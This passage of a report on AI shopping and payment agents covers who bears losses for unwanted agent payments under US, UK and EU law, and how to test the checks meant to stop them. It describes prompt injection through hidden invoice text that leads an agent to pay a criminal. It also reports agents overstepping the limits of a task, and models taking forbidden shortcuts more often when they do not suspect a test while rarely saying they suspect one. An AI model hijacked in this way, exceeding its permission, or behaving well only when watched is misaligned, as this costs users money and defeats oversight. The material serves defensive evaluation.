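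| Scheme | Proof of the agent's identity | Proof of permission to pay | Proof of the user's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa TAP | Operator's signature, checked against Visa's directory | None by itself | None |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | TAP signature and registration | Credentials for one shop and amount | Instruction approved with a passkey, checked by Visa |
| Mastercard agent token | Registration with Mastercard | Token and verification code | Spending limits only, checked by the network |
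| Verifiable Intent | Agent's key, but not who operates it | Agent's signed payment record | Conditions signed by the user's device |
| ACP | AI company's access key, sometimes a signature | Token for one shop, checkout and maximum amount | None signed by the user |
| x402 | Wallet address only | Signed transfer | None |
| EMVCo's Intent Services (draft) | Possible later addition | None by itself | Shared record of what the user authorized |

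## Settling who pays when an authorized action was not wanted

If Dana's agent sends $1,840 to a criminal, who bears the loss usually depends on whether the payment was legally authorized. A bank must generally refund a payment its customer didn't authorize, but it can normally leave the loss with a customer who did authorize the payment, even if they were deceived. "Authorized" is closer to "Dana let this agent pay" than to "Dana wanted this payment", so the law, like her company's access controls, can treat a payment she didn't want as authorized.

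### Consumer payments in the United States

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from US consumers' accounts. Under its definition, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a transfer is unauthorized only if someone other than the consumer started it without "actual authority" and the consumer got no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access to the account, which probably includes a password or token given to an AI agent.

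Under the Federal Reserve's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation E*, a consumer who gives someone access is fully liable even if that person goes beyond what the consumer allowed, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person is no longer authorized. If you lend your nephew a debit card for groceries and he buys a television, you pay for it. A bank can argue that the same rule applies to an AI agent, so anyone who stops trusting an agent should notify the bank as well as switch the agent off.

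The bank's argument has a weak point, because the exclusion concerns a "person" and software isn't one. But a court could still rule against the consumer, either by treating the agent's maker as the person or by treating the agent as the consumer's own tool, which would mean the consumer made the transfer.

A consumer has a better case when prompt injection caused the transfer. The commentary counts a transfer as unauthorized if a criminal obtained the access device through fraud or robbery. The CFPB took a broad view of such fraud in December 2021, in answers about person-to-person payments that a bankers' association called "not favorable for banks" (OBA, 2022). Whether the same reasoning covers a hijacked agent, which lets a criminal use the password without obtaining it, is untested.

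### Business transfers in the United States

Regulation E doesn't protect Dana, because she pays Acme from a company account. Most business transfers fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the US states have adopted. The bank and the company agree on a security procedure, such as a password plus a one-time code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the bank can treat a payment order as the company's even if nobody at the company authorized it. The company can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got in through its own systems or information. A criminal who hijacks Dana's agent gets in through her company's system, so this exception probably won't help her.

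Another part of the rule might help the company, because it requires the bank to comply with any written instruction from the company that restricts which orders the bank may accept. If the bank has agreed to pay only listed account numbers and pays a different one, it can't rely on the security procedure. A payee list held by the bank is therefore useful in a dispute as well as beforehand.

A mismatch between the payee's name and the account number rarely helps the payer. Under Article 4A, the bank that receives the money may rely on the number alone unless it actually knows that the name and number identify different people. In *Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage* (2025), a company lost about $559,000 after following a spoofed email about a supplier's new bank details. A federal appeals court ruled for the credit union that held the criminal's account. Its software had flagged the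 mismatch, but no employee had looked at the warnings, so the credit union didn't have actual knowledge.

### Consent in the UK and the EU

Under the UK's *Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a payment is authorized only if the payer has consented to it. The payer can consent in advance, so one permission can cover many payments. It is less clear what that permission covers when an agent makes the payment.

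RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, describes a case very close to Dana's. A very small business lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000, and hidden text in an invoice makes the agent pay a criminal's account. The bank can argue that the owner authorized the agent to pay invoices, while the owner can argue that the agent was only allowed to pay existing suppliers at verified accounts, not to choose the recipient. The rules don't settle which permission a customer grants when setting up an agent. I expect a written specification that fixes the account number would strengthen the owner's argument considerably.

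The new EU Payment Services Regulation is not yet law. Parliament's economic committee approved it on December 1, 2026, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that the final vote is listed for December 14. The wider payee-name check would apply 27 months after the regulation enters into force, six months later than most of the other rules.

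During the negotiations, Parliament wanted to tie authorization to what the payer intended, based on "full knowledge of relevant facts" such as the recipient and purpose. That is close to asking whether Dana would want the payment if she saw exactly what it was. DIGITALEUROPE's *PSR* (2024), a statement from a technology trade group, objected that this made authorization subjective. The agreed text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), is vaguer. It acknowledges that a customer may authorize a payment on "manipulated premises" and says courts should consider the circumstances. It also says a record of strong authentication isn't necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorized a payment.

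The regulation would also entitle consumers to a full refund if a criminal deceives them by posing as their bank, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. This rule would not cover business customers or fraud by a criminal posing as Acme. Dana would have a better claim if her bank made a mistake in the payee-name check, because it would then have to refund the transfer. She would have no such claim if the bank reported a mismatch and her agent went ahead with the transfer anyway.

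### Agency law and automated contracts

If Dana's agent buys the wrong cartridge, the shop will ask whether the order binds her. For human agents, the law distinguishes two kinds of authority. Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. Apparent authority covers what an outsider reasonably believes the agent may do, based on the principal's conduct. Suppose Dana's clerk has ordered toner from Office Shop for years, and this morning she told him to stop. If he orders a cartridge anyway, he has no actual authority, but the shop can probably hold her to the order because she never told it that he had to stop.

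Software doesn't fit this scheme well. US agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) adds that a program can't be held legally responsible. Dana can't recover $139 from her agent. She could make a claim against its maker, but the maker's terms of service probably limit what it owes her.

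Treating the agent as a tool may also leave Dana worse off than if she had employed a person. If a junior clerk orders a $9,000 printer from a shop he has never dealt with, Dana may escape the contract because he had neither kind of authority. If her software does the same, the shop can argue that she ordered the printer herself, just as if she had mistyped a quantity. She would then have to rely on the law of mistake, which helps mainly when the other side knew or should have known of the error. Courts could apply the rules on authority to software by analogy, but it is unclear whether they will.

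The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), in force in every US state except New York, allows two programs to form a valid contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, which applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person being bound.

UETA also lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program undo the transaction if the program gave no chance to correct the mistake. The individual must report the error promptly, return what arrived and not have benefited from it. The rule was written for cases like a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page, whereas Dana's own program made the mistake. A shop can also defeat the claim by showing the agent a final cart that it could have corrected.

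### Dana's three errors

Her company would probably lose the $1,840 sent to the changed account. It would still owe Acme, which never received the money, so the total cost could be $3,680 for an $1,840 invoice. She might shift some of this to Acme if Acme's carelessness let the criminal into its email. A claim against the agent's maker is plausible if hidden text hijacked the agent, and weaker if the forged invoice would have fooled a careful clerk, but both claims are untested.

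The second payment is easier to recover because Acme has no right to keep it. Acme will probably refund it or credit it to the next invoice, and Dana's company bears a loss mainly if Acme goes bankrupt first. Whether the bank can charge the company for both payments depends on what caused the duplicate. If the agent sent two orders, both were authorized. If it sent one order and the bank executed it twice, the bank can't charge the company for the second. Under Article 4A, if the bank and the company agreed on a procedure to catch mistaken duplicates, and the company followed it but the bank didn't, the bank has to cover the second payment and recover it from Acme.

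The company is probably bound by the purchase of the wrong toner, so getting a refund depends on the shop's return policy. European consumers can usually return online purchases within 14 days, but that right doesn't cover purchases for a business. If the product page falsely listed the cartridge as fitting Dana's printer, the shop is responsible. Dana should return the cartridge quickly, because keeping it could count as approving the order.

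### The UK's reimbursement rule for scams

Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse many victims of authorized push payment (APP) scams, although the victims made the payments themselves. The rule covers individuals, charities and microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), the official evaluation, the main limits are:

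- The maximum is £85,000 per claim, and the bank may deduct up to £100.
- The victim must report the scam within 13 months.
- The bank can refuse a customer who didn't take enough care, for example by ignoring a relevant warning.
- Payments to crypto exchanges and most payments between a person's own accounts are outside the rule, as are ordinary disputes about goods.

The UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that banks reimbursed 88% of the money lost in the rule's first 18 months and rejected 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care. Frontier Economics found a lower rate when it also counted scams that the rule doesn't cover: 65%, up from 54% before the rule. The rate ranged from 21% to 94% between firms, partly because they recorded their data differently.

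The evaluation also found that the monthly value of scams over the UK's main instant payment system was about 21% lower than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and claims handling, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

It is hard to tell how much of the fall the rule caused, because it applied to the whole market at once and left no comparison group. The best evidence that it helped is that scams fell most at firms with the highest fraud rates beforehand, which had the most to gain from improving. The evaluation covers only the first year and leaves out many long-running scams that victims hadn't yet reported. The number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, though mainly among lower-value scams. UK Finance's figures also show scam claims rising in 2025, but this is a weaker reason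 for caution. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, so its figures probably include many investment scams from before the rule.

#### Does the rule cover agents?

The RUSI commentary points out that the rule protects a consumer whom a criminal manipulates, deceives or persuades. If the criminal deceives only the agent, a bank could say that nobody deceived the customer. An agent's payment may therefore qualify for neither the refund for unauthorized payments nor the refund for deceived customers. This would be odd, since a business owner who personally falls for a forged invoice would get the money back, while one whose agent pays it might not.

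### Should someone reimburse agents' mistakes?

The best argument for reimbursement is that it puts the cost on companies that can reduce the errors. Dana can't inspect her agent's model or stop a criminal from opening a bank account, but her agent's maker and the two banks can address these problems. In the UK, receiving banks strengthened their controls after they became liable for half of each refund. But the current rule doesn't make the agent's maker pay anything, so extending it unchanged would leave out the company with the most control over prompt injection.

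One objection to refunds is that users will become careless, which the Council of the EU gives as a reason not to refund every fraud. British experience is mildly reassuring, since A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) notes that the regulator saw no evidence of significant moral hazard. But only 24% of consumers had heard of the rule, and the rest could not have become careless because of it. With agents, a user who expects refunds also has less reason to set a low spending limit or read the specification.

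False claims are a more serious problem. A person who regrets a purchase can say "my agent misunderstood me", and nobody can directly check what they wanted. A false scam claim is harder to make, because the person usually has to explain who contacted them and what was said.

The cost of refunds depends on which mistakes they cover. If 0.5% of $139 toner orders are unwanted, refunding all of them costs about 70 cents per order placed, not counting false claims. Refunding only the orders that send money to a criminal costs about 1.4 cents per order placed, if that happens once in 10,000 orders.

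These objections are good reasons to limit reimbursement, but I don't think they rule it out. A workable rule would refund any payment that violates the specification the user approved. If Dana's record contains Acme's real account and the agent pays another one, the maker or a bank refunds her, and nobody has to guess what she wanted. If she approved the wrong cartridge, she returns it to the shop. If a criminal persuaded her to approve the new account, the ordinary scam rule applies.

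This rule rewards makers for writing vague specifications, because a payment can't break a limit that the specification never set. A regulator could deal with this by requiring certain fields, such as the account number, and deciding the dispute against the maker if they are missing.

### The evidence a dispute needs

Banks often can't apply any such rule today. At a US banking conference described in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), panelists discussed how a bank could verify what a shopper had delegated to software, since it may see only what the agent spent. Five records would let an outsider work out what went wrong:

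| Record | For Dana's invoice |
|---|---|
| Request | Her exact sentence and when she sent it |
| Specification | One payment of $1,840 to account 000123456789 for invoice A-2217 |
| What she was shown | The text and figures on the approval screen, and her answer |
| Action | Every payment order the agent sent, with its identifier and time |
| Receipt | The bank's payment number, the amount and the account that received the money |

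An investigator can compare each record with the one before it. If the specification doesn't match the request, the software misinterpreted the request. If the screen omitted or changed part of the specification, the user's approval is weak evidence. If the action violates the specification, the agent made a mistake and the check failed to stop it. If the receipt doesn't match the action, the bank or the shop has to explain why. The recorded actions also show whether two payments to Acme came from two orders or from one order that the bank executed twice.

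The payment can be unwanted even when all five match. In the forged-invoice case, this happens if the criminal's account number was already in the specification. The investigator then needs to know where that number came from, so the specification should record the source of each value.

The agent must not be able to edit any of these records, and its maker shouldn't hold the only copy, since the maker may have to pay. One solution is to send a hash of each record to the bank when it is created. The bank then learns nothing about Dana's messages unless she starts a dispute, and neither side can alter the records unnoticed. Deleting the logs after 90 days would be a mistake, because the deadline for claims in the UK is 13 months.

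#### What AP2's mandates add

AP2 supplies parts of this evidence for purchases. Its mandates record the specification and the action, and its receipts record the result. AP2 doesn't determine who pays, but its stated aim is to provide "supporting evidence" that payment networks can use when setting their own liability rules.

Suppose Dana complains that she received a TN-60 cartridge. If her open mandate allows only a TN-40, the mandates show that the shop accepted an order it should have rejected. If the agent wrote TN-60 in the mandate and she approved it, the mandates help the shop defeat her claim. They don't include her request or the approval screen, so the agent's maker would have to supply those records, and it may not want to.

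### Regulators and courts in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have so far said more about which companies need permission to offer agents than about who pays for a mistake. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) summarizes guidance that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in November 2026. The FCA is mainly concerned with agents that start transactions, move money, arrange loans or make investments. Their makers must work out which of these activities require regulatory authorization, and a product that doesn't need it at launch may need it after an update. PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA also plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability. That framework would be the natural place to say what a customer consents to when setting up an agent.

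Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, explains that under the EU's new regulation, a purchase an agent makes at the customer's request wouldn't qualify for the authentication exemption for card payments started by the merchant. A payment under a standing mandate given to the merchant itself still could. The maker of Dana's agent therefore couldn't avoid asking her to authenticate by describing the agent's toner order as the shop's own charge.

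In the best-known court case about a shopping agent, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over its Comet browser, which can shop in a customer's Amazon account. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to stop, finding that Comet probably entered the accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court temporarily paused the order about a week later. Dana's consent may therefore not be enough to let her agent use a shop, but the case doesn't decide who pays if the agent buys the wrong toner there.

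## Testing whether the checks work

Someone who collects enough of the records used to settle disputes over individual payments can also learn from them how often a check fails. To find out before Dana loses money, a developer has to build a test, and a badly built test can make a useless check look excellent.

### What to measure

Many tests of agents count only finished tasks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *What Benchmarks Don’t Measure*, object that this leaves out whether the agent should have gone ahead at all. An agent that pays a forged invoice has, after all, finished its task. Someone evaluating Dana's checks needs six measures:

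| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Miss rate for each cause | Unwanted actions allowed, divided by unwanted actions proposed, separately for wrong recipients, repeats, wrong items and so on |
| False-alarm rate | Wanted actions stopped, divided by wanted actions proposed |
| Tasks completed | Share of tasks finished correctly, with and without the check |
| Delay | Added time for a typical task and for the slowest 5% |
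| Loss after limits | Money lost once spending limits and refunds have had their effect |
| Interruptions | Questions to the user per 100 tasks |

An overall miss rate can rank two checks in the wrong order. Suppose a test contains ten unwanted payments of $1,840 each, two to criminals and eight duplicates to suppliers. Check A misses one payment to a criminal, so its miss rate is 10%. Check B misses three duplicates, so its miss rate is 30%. But if suppliers return nine out of ten duplicates, B's three misses together cost $552 on average, while A's one miss costs $1,840.

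It also helps to score misses and false alarms together. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, pair each forbidden use of some data with a permitted use that the task requires. If $D$ is 1 when the forbidden use happens and $A$ is 1 when the permitted use is completed, the score for the pair is

$$C = (1-D)\,A.$$

Each test pairs a forbidden value with a permitted one, and a check passes only if it withholds the first and lets the second through, so a check that blocks everything scores zero. In tests on teams of agents, a reviewer that considered only the type of data usually withheld the forbidden value but never passed a pair, because it failed to let the permitted value through. The score rose to about 99% when the system also tracked which item was which and ordinary code enforced the decision.

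### Building the test set

The best unwanted actions for a test are real ones, found through users' refusals, complaints, and reversals such as refunds, cancelled orders and restored files. The developer should save the records as they were at the time of each action, since a check tested with today's supplier list may catch an error that it would have missed then. These cases include only mistakes that somebody noticed, so the test set also needs a random sample of actions that nobody complained about.

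Attacks shouldn't dominate the test set. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) point out that much of the research on leaks of sensitive data concerns attackers, although an agent can also expose data during routine work.

Ambiguous requests are easier to write from a template with a fixed rule for which targets each request covers, as Ji and colleagues did. The prompt shouldn't state the limit under test unless real users would state it. *Overeager Coding Agents* runs each scenario with and without such a statement, changing nothing else. It also keeps a scenario only if a scripted reckless agent sets off more of its traps than a scripted cautious one, since a scenario that both fail equally can't distinguish cautious agents from reckless ones.

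Pairs of identical actions, as in *Same Action, Different Justification*, show whether a check uses the right evidence. Each of Dana's errors has a harmless twin:

| Action | Wanted if | Unwanted if |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $1,840 to Acme's usual account for invoice A-2217 | Nobody has paid it | The agent paid it an hour ago and lost the confirmation |
| Pay $1,840 to a new account | Acme confirmed the account by phone | Only an emailed invoice shows it |
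| Order a TN-60 cartridge | Dana has a new printer that takes it | Her printer takes a TN-40 |

The test also needs a complete record of what happened, because any effect missing from the log will be counted as harmless. Coding agents can edit files with built-in tools that bypass the shell, so *Overeager Coding Agents* logs both shell commands and built-in tool calls, and compares the files before and after each run. Dana's bank statement is a better record of payments than the agent's log.

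The test software can distort the results. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) tested security software for agents, one version of which included a monitor for unusual activity. The test sent about 250 samples a second, and the monitor flagged that speed as suspicious, which inflated its false-alarm rate.

### Who labels the cases

Dana is the best judge of whether she wanted an action, provided someone asks her soon afterwards, shows her who really owns the account, and doesn't tell her what the check decided. Other people can use records to determine whether she had authorized it. At least two people who don't work on the check should do this independently.

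Jing and colleagues had three people with security experience label 200 cases, and all three agreed on 186. After discussing the other 14, they changed the majority's label in 3. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.91. They concede that people from medicine, law or finance might read some of the policies differently, so someone who pays invoices for a living should help to label Dana's cases.

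A model can do much of the labeling if people check a sample. Ji and colleagues did this for their 253 actions, and a person agreed with the model on 44 of the 50 sampled. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%. Reversing only those six is a mild test, though, because the same rate of disagreement across all 253 actions would affect about 30 labels.

Some disagreements will remain after discussion, and settling them by majority vote discards information. If two careful people can't agree on whether Dana's request covered an action, the agent should probably have asked her. The evaluator can label these cases "should ask", as a third category, and count asking the user as the right answer. The evaluator should also report the results with and without these cases, as Jing and colleagues did for two cases that remained open to interpretation.

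### Reading small samples

A miss rate of 17% on Anthropic's 52 overeager actions corresponds to about 9 misses. If $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of cases and $z$ is 1.96, an approximate 95% interval for the true rate (the Wilson interval) is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With $\hat p = 9/52$, this gives the range of roughly 9% to 30% mentioned earlier. Narrowing it to about five percentage points on either side would take roughly 220 cases. Splitting a small set by cause makes the estimates even less certain. If 13 of the 52 cases were repeated actions and the check caught them all, its true miss rate for repeats could still be about 20%.

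When none of $n$ trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, by the same reasoning that determined how many good payments an agent needs to earn a higher limit. None of the 720 prompt injections against auto mode succeeded, so if the attempts were independent, the true success rate is probably below about 0.4%. But the test ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and a model that resists a scenario once will probably resist it again. If the repeats add no information, $n$ is 72 and the bound is about 4%.

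The truth lies somewhere between. If $k$ is the number of repeats and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, from 0 to 1, the effective number of attempts is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the bound is 2.3%. The testers had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so none of these figures covers an attacker who adapts to the current model.

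A confidence interval accounts for chance in sampling, but not for a sample that differs from real use. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* reports zero false alarms in 10,000 samples generated from templates, which gives an upper bound of 0.038% on the false-alarm rate. It acknowledges that such a test can't show how the software handles kinds of text it wasn't tuned for. The kind of sample also matters for the two miss rates for auto mode. Ji and colleagues' 81% has an interval of 74% to 87%, which they calculated by resampling whole prompts because actions from one prompt aren't independent. This doesn't overlap with the other rate's interval of 9% to 30%, so the gap comes from the different kinds of request rather than from chance.

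### What a second layer adds

If one check misses 10% of unwanted actions and another misses 20%, it is tempting to multiply the rates and expect 2% to get past both. This works only if the checks fail independently. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers shows why that is a bad assumption:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
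| Automatic check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed. If their errors were independent of the check's, they would have stopped about 16, or their usual 13.6%. A shortfall that large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, if the 1,053 trials were independent. Presumably, commands that look harmless to a model also tend to look harmless to a person. Adding the testers to the automatic check would have lowered its miss rate from 11.0% to only 10.4%, instead of the 9.5% expected from multiplying the two miss rates.

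If any layer can stop an action by itself, all that the separate miss rates establish is

$$0 \le m_{\text{all}} \le \min(m_1, \dots, m_k).$$

The combined miss rate could be zero if each layer catches what the others miss, or as high as the best layer's if the others add nothing. To find out, the evaluator has to run every layer on the same cases, even after an earlier layer has stopped the action, and record each decision. The upper limit assumes that the layers don't affect each other, but a person who knows that software has already checked a payment may read it less carefully.

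The combined false-alarm rate, by contrast, is at least that of the worst layer and at most the sum of all the layers' rates. Jing and colleagues' results show both effects. Of 448 forbidden requests, one of OpenAI's guard models wrongly approved 12 and a small Qwen model wrongly approved 261. If their errors were independent, both models would have approved about 7 of the same requests, but they both approved 11. Of 767 legitimate requests, the guard model failed to approve 179 and the Qwen model 111. Requiring both to approve blocked 264. Adding the Qwen model to the guard model therefore prevented one wrong approval and blocked another 85 legitimate requests.

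Layers that use different evidence should fail together less often. A persuasive product page won't cause code that compares account numbers to fail, but wrong supplier records will cause that code and every other check to fail.

### Live attacks and the worst case

In a live test, someone plants forged invoices or hidden instructions and counts how often the damage happens. This measures the agent and its checks together, which is what Dana cares about, but a low count may reflect the agent's own good behavior rather than the checks. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, a gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. With no gate and a neutral rules file, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. The gate stopped the attempts it faced, but there were few of them.

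Suppose Dana's agent receives 200 forged invoices and, with the check off, tries to pay 10 of them. With the check on, 2 of those payments go through. The whole system fails on 1% of the forged invoices, which is a useful figure for current attacks. The check itself misses 20% of the attempted payments, but that rate is based on only ten cases.

The worst-case method that Tiffany and colleagues used for Sapien avoids this problem by treating the agent as fully hijacked. Dana would send payment calls directly to the policy engine, so all 200 forgeries test the check. A good result will still hold if a new attack fools the agent completely.

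This method doesn't estimate how often attacks will succeed, because it leaves out the agent's resistance to them. It covers only the goals that the evaluator thought of, and failing to find a way past the checks doesn't prove that none exists. It also suits fixed rules better than a judge model, which has no fixed list of permitted actions to search. Both kinds of test are worth running, because the worst case should determine how much money the agent can reach, and live tests show how much trouble to expect within that limit.

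### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may behave better when it suspects that someone is testing it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's share fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls this quick experiment very tentative. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) likewise reports that covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test.

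Reading the agent's output for signs that it suspects a test won't solve this. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

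A low rate of unwanted actions in a test is therefore weak evidence that the agent will behave well in real use. This is less of a problem when testing the check itself, because the evaluator can submit the bad action directly instead of waiting for the agent to try it. A policy engine returns the same result whether or not a payment is a test, but a judge model might not, so the judge's test cases should come from real sessions, with realistic names, amounts and dates.

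### Changes after the test

Test results apply only to the combination of model, harness, tools and rules tested. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one harness and 27.7% in another. A small change to a tool can matter as much. If the bank renames the "account" input to "destination", a rule that restricts "account" may no longer restrict anything.

A change can also make some wanted actions fail even when the totals improve. When Jing and colleagues changed how two judges formatted their answers, some legitimate requests started succeeding and others stopped in five of six runs, with net changes from 3 fewer to 27 more. They recommend choosing beforehand a list of legitimate requests that must always succeed, and not letting gains elsewhere make up for losing one. Rerunning a test needn't be expensive, as Ji and colleagues' 128 prompts took about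 six hours and cost $16.09.

Once the agent is in use, someone should keep reviewing a sample of both allowed and blocked actions. Anthropic graded flagged sessions on two scales: how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The second scale is worth copying because it separates a deletion the user ordered from one the agent chose on its own. Reviewers can't estimate the overall rate of harm from flagged sessions, because these leave out whatever the flagging missed.

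The number of blocks is also a poor measure of whether a check works. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a denial, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work". It might be, but a check that blocked actions in a random 10% of sessions would produce the same figure. A sudden change in the number of blocks is more informative, because a tool may have changed or some calls may no longer be reaching the check.

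### An acceptance checklist for Dana's agent

The thresholds here are starting points for an agent that makes about 20 payments a month:

| Test | Accept if |
|---|---|
| Try to pay through the browser, the shell and every other tool | No payment avoids the check |
| Submit payments for 60 different forged invoices directly to the check | None goes through (which still allows a true miss rate of up to 5%) |
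| Cut the connection after the bank pays Acme, then retry at once, the next day and in a new session | The bank statement shows one payment |
| Run 30 toner pairs in which the same cartridge is right for one printer and wrong for another | At least 27 pairs pass, and the agent asks about any cartridge it can't match |
| Replay 200 past payments that Dana wanted | The check stops no more than 2, and none from the list that must always succeed |
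| Count questions and delay during that replay | No more than 10 questions, and a typical delay under two minutes |
| Turn off every check except the spending limits and let a test attacker control the agent | The loss in one day stays within $1,990 |
| Change the model, harness, tools or rules | The agent can't pay without Dana's approval until it has passed the tests again |
| Review 50 actions a month, including every blocked payment | A named person does it and can suspend the agent |
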